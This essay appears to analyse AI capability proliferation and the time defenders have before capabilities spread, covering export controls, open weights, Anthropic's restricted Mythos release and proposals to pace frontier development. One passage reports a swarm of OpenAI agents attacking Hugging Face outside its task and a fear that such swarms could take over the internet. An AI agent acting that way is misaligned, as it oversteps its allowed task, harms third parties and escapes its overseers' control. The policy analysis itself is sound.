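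The effect of a rule against publishing weights also depends on how capable the model is. K3 was far worse than the strongest American models at turning browser flaws into attacks, so the rule would have prevented few such attacks while keeping K3 from many legitimate users. The same rule would prevent many more attacks if it covered the strongest American models, but it would also leave a much more valuable capability in the hands of a few companies. A ban based on tests of dangerous abilities would separate these cases better than one based on training compute or the developer's nationality, although testers can miss an ability that users later bring out with further training.

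The withdrawal in June shows how restriction can help with one aim while harming the other. For 19 days, criminals could not misuse Anthropic's two best models and competitors could not distil them, but companies also could not use them to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic still had the weights, so the order widened the gap between what the company and its customers could do. A permanent order would have kept the capability from spreading in this form, but it would also have left one private company as the only holder of a model that the state considered too powerful for the public.

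Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would involve a similar trade-off, but with a different balance. The threat of listing might deter other developers from using fraudulent accounts and protect the income that pays for frontier research. But American developers, including those of Olmo 3 and Inkling, also learn from Chinese open-weight models. If they lost legal access to new ones, they would depend more on the few American companies that sell access to the best closed models. Those companies commonly forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing products. Listing Moonshot also would not stop criminals from using copies of K3 they had already downloaded.

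## What the delay before a capability spreads can be used for

Chip controls, secrecy and limits on release can delay a capability's spread but seldom prevent it, so much of their value depends on how people use the extra time. Heim and Pilz call this time a "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of their 2023 paper with Nicholas Brown. Most dangerous capabilities require strong models, so the developers with the most compute will usually encounter them first. Those developers can then warn governments and build defences before smaller groups reach the same level.

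In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner named the delay before a capability spreads the "adaptation buffer". Toner was responding to people who want to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Because a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, such a policy would have to cover more and more people and increasingly ordinary equipment. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

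Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, this bottleneck made nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable, though it still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. AI chips are a comparable bottleneck only near the frontier. Toner thinks export controls can limit who builds a cluster of 100,000 chips but can't stop someone from setting up eight in a basement.

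Toner still favours short delays, provided people use them to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, not a replacement.

### What has to fit inside the buffer

Before the buffer ends, someone has to test the new model and recognise the danger, warn the people who can act, develop a defence and get it into use. For any one threat these steps mostly have to follow one another, so

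time to spare = buffer − (testing + warning + development + deployment)

Testers might need a month to establish that a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and two weeks to decide whom to tell. Security researchers customarily give a program's maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If most users install the fix within another three months, the whole process takes seven and a half months. Open-weight models are three to eight months behind the frontier, so most users would have the fix at best two weeks before an open-weight model could find the flaw, and at worst four and a half months after.

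Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by holding a model back, which makes the buffer end later. They can also improve forecasting, so that the buffer starts earlier because people can prepare for a capability before any model has it. Toner's example of forecasting is the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

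### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's release of Mythos is the clearest case of a developer deliberately delaying the spread of a capability. On 7 April 2026 the company gave a preview of the model to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and kept it from the public. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which maintain much of the world's most widely used software. Anthropic said that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Fixing the flaws would take longer than finding them had. OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed theirs by the time of the announcement, but over 99 per cent of the others were still unpatched.

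| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Anthropic finished Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Anthropic finishes Mythos (Cloutier and colleagues' assumption) | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected organisations get the preview | 51 |
| About 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, which is based on Mythos | 114 |
| 27 July | Moonshot posts the weights of Kimi K3 | 162 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos's estimated score for general ability | 250 |

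Moonshot launched its K3 model on 16 July but waited 11 days to post the weights, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Until then, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model.

The October date comes from a comment in an online discussion, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), that gives K3.1 Pro's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 162. That is just above scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos. Chinese models reached that level six and a half months after the preview, instead of the projected 9 to 14 months. However, a one-point difference is well within the margin of error, and the index measures general ability. The buffer was probably longer in hacking, since K3 was still far behind the strongest American models in July.

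Some defenders also had a much longer buffer than others. By the general score, the selected organisations had 199 days between the preview and K3.1 Pro. Everyone else had 136 days from the release of Fable 5, minus the 19 days in June when the US government had Anthropic's best models withdrawn. Many defenders still could not use the model fully, because American companies block many questions about hacking.

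A hospital that runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's early access as soon as it installs the updates, but it benefits much less if its scanners run old software that nobody maintains. Toner therefore suggests a large programme to teach the operators of critical infrastructure about the coming threats and help them change their practices. Other suggestions are to build the best models' abilities into common security software before attackers have them, and to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

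A better model helps defenders find a flaw and write the fix sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time users take to install the fix. Defenders therefore still need these preparations, although some people argue that whoever has the newest model can use it to defeat attacks by older ones. Heim and Pilz add that large developers can afford to run more copies of their models. Toner thinks using newer models for defense will work to some extent in some cases.

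### Biology

The same steps take much longer in biology. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Scientists had never developed a vaccine so fast, but 11 months is longer than the three to eight months that AI capabilities take to spread in most recent measurements. A year after the first authorisations, most people in the poorest countries were still unvaccinated.

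Some of the defences on Toner's list are quicker. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, require companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders, and expand disease monitoring. They could do much of this within months if they spent the money. Researchers have tried for decades to develop a universal flu vaccine, which is also on the list, without success. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. They want governments to respond early to such capabilities, if necessary by tightening access to compute.

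Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had just reported that Deep Research, its AI research assistant, was close to giving such help. By June 2026 an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's best model of December 2025, so this buffer may have ended. But a model can do well on most tests and still have little knowledge of how to grow viruses. Laboratory work also involves a good deal of the tacit knowledge that slowed weapons programmes.

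### Capabilities that spread without a buffer

The delay gives others time to prepare only if large developers discover a danger first. Heim and Pilz note an exception in biology, where a specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help a weapon-maker without needing much compute. A small group could build such a model before any large developer had tested for the danger, so nobody would get a warning.

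Toner points out that a new technique could also make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. If someone published such a technique, everyone with the weights could have the capability almost at once. This is the laptop world, in which the scarce input is an idea. Defenders can prepare for such a technique only by making society harder to attack in general.

### Slowing the frontier

Developers could also gain time by slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI models had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Developers could use an extra year or two to make their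 models reliably do what people intend. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Development would continue throughout. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports the distinction between pacing and a pause, because a country that stops may have to restart from a worse position. But Leicht observes that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice.

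Slowing down makes a dangerous capability appear later, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the delay before the capability spreads, which depends on how followers react. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the United States' current lead over China doesn't show what the gap would be if American companies slowed. This is their objection to the common view that the United States can slow down by about as much as it leads without falling behind. They divide the capability of Chinese models into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work.

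This division is useful but doesn't quite answer their question. If American research slowed, Chinese companies would have less to distil and less help from new American models, but their smuggled chips would still work.

### If followers copy, and if they are limited by compute

An example shows how much depends on the followers. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and would reach a dangerous capability in six months at its present pace, but it halves that pace. The table shows how many months from now each developer would have the capability.

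| Case | Leader | Follower | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader doesn't slow down | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| The leader slows; the follower relies on its own work and matches the leader's old pace | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| The leader slows; the follower copies each model seven months later | 12 | 19 | 7 |
| The leader slows and blocks copying; the follower's own work goes at half the leader's old pace | 12 | 26 | 14 |

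If the follower relies on its own work, slowing down uses up nearly the whole buffer. The follower still reaches the capability on the same day, and overtakes the leader a month later. If the follower can only copy, slowing down delays the capability by six months for everyone, and defenders still get their seven months after that. In the last case, the follower had been keeping up only because copying made up for its shortage of chips, and without copying it takes twice as long.

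In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down because China is short of compute. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's research with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

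If Parrack is right, a Chinese laboratory working alone would progress at about half the American pace, as in the last row of the table. But according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, so something must have made up the difference. Copying is the obvious explanation. Another is better research in China, in which case the second row of the table would be closer to the truth. Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes, so the United States can't yet know how much of its lead it would lose by slowing down.

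Copying also weakens Parrack's own argument. Parrack recognises that a lead is "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or distilling a model, and concludes that American companies should use the time they gain to improve their security. tilmanr and Schaeffer give priority to limiting distillation, because its contribution is plausibly large and companies can do something about it. Either measure would make the outcome in the last row of the table more likely, but only if export controls continue to hold. Blocking copying would do much less if China could buy all the chips it wanted.

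Parrack adds that moving at full speed also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to make its weights more secure and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

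Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that modelled the delay and found it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two figures measure different things. Anthropic could lose its place among American companies in six weeks, but its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the next training run should start from a better recipe.

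*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland's estimates assume that the waiting period applies to every new model from now on.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
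|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide distributions. They suggest that a short wait for every model achieves more than one long delay to a training run, because each wait keeps the newest model out of research. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would also use up at least half of a seven-month lead if China progressed independently.

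How long a slowdown must last therefore matters as much as whether followers copy. Abu Baker thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down by a month without China's agreement, and even in the second row of the table, a month's delay shortens the lead by at most a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain China. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. Even the shorter period that Amodei wants could be too long for the United States to manage alone. At half speed, developers need two years to gain one extra year, and a follower that kept up the old pace by itself would overtake them after 14 months.
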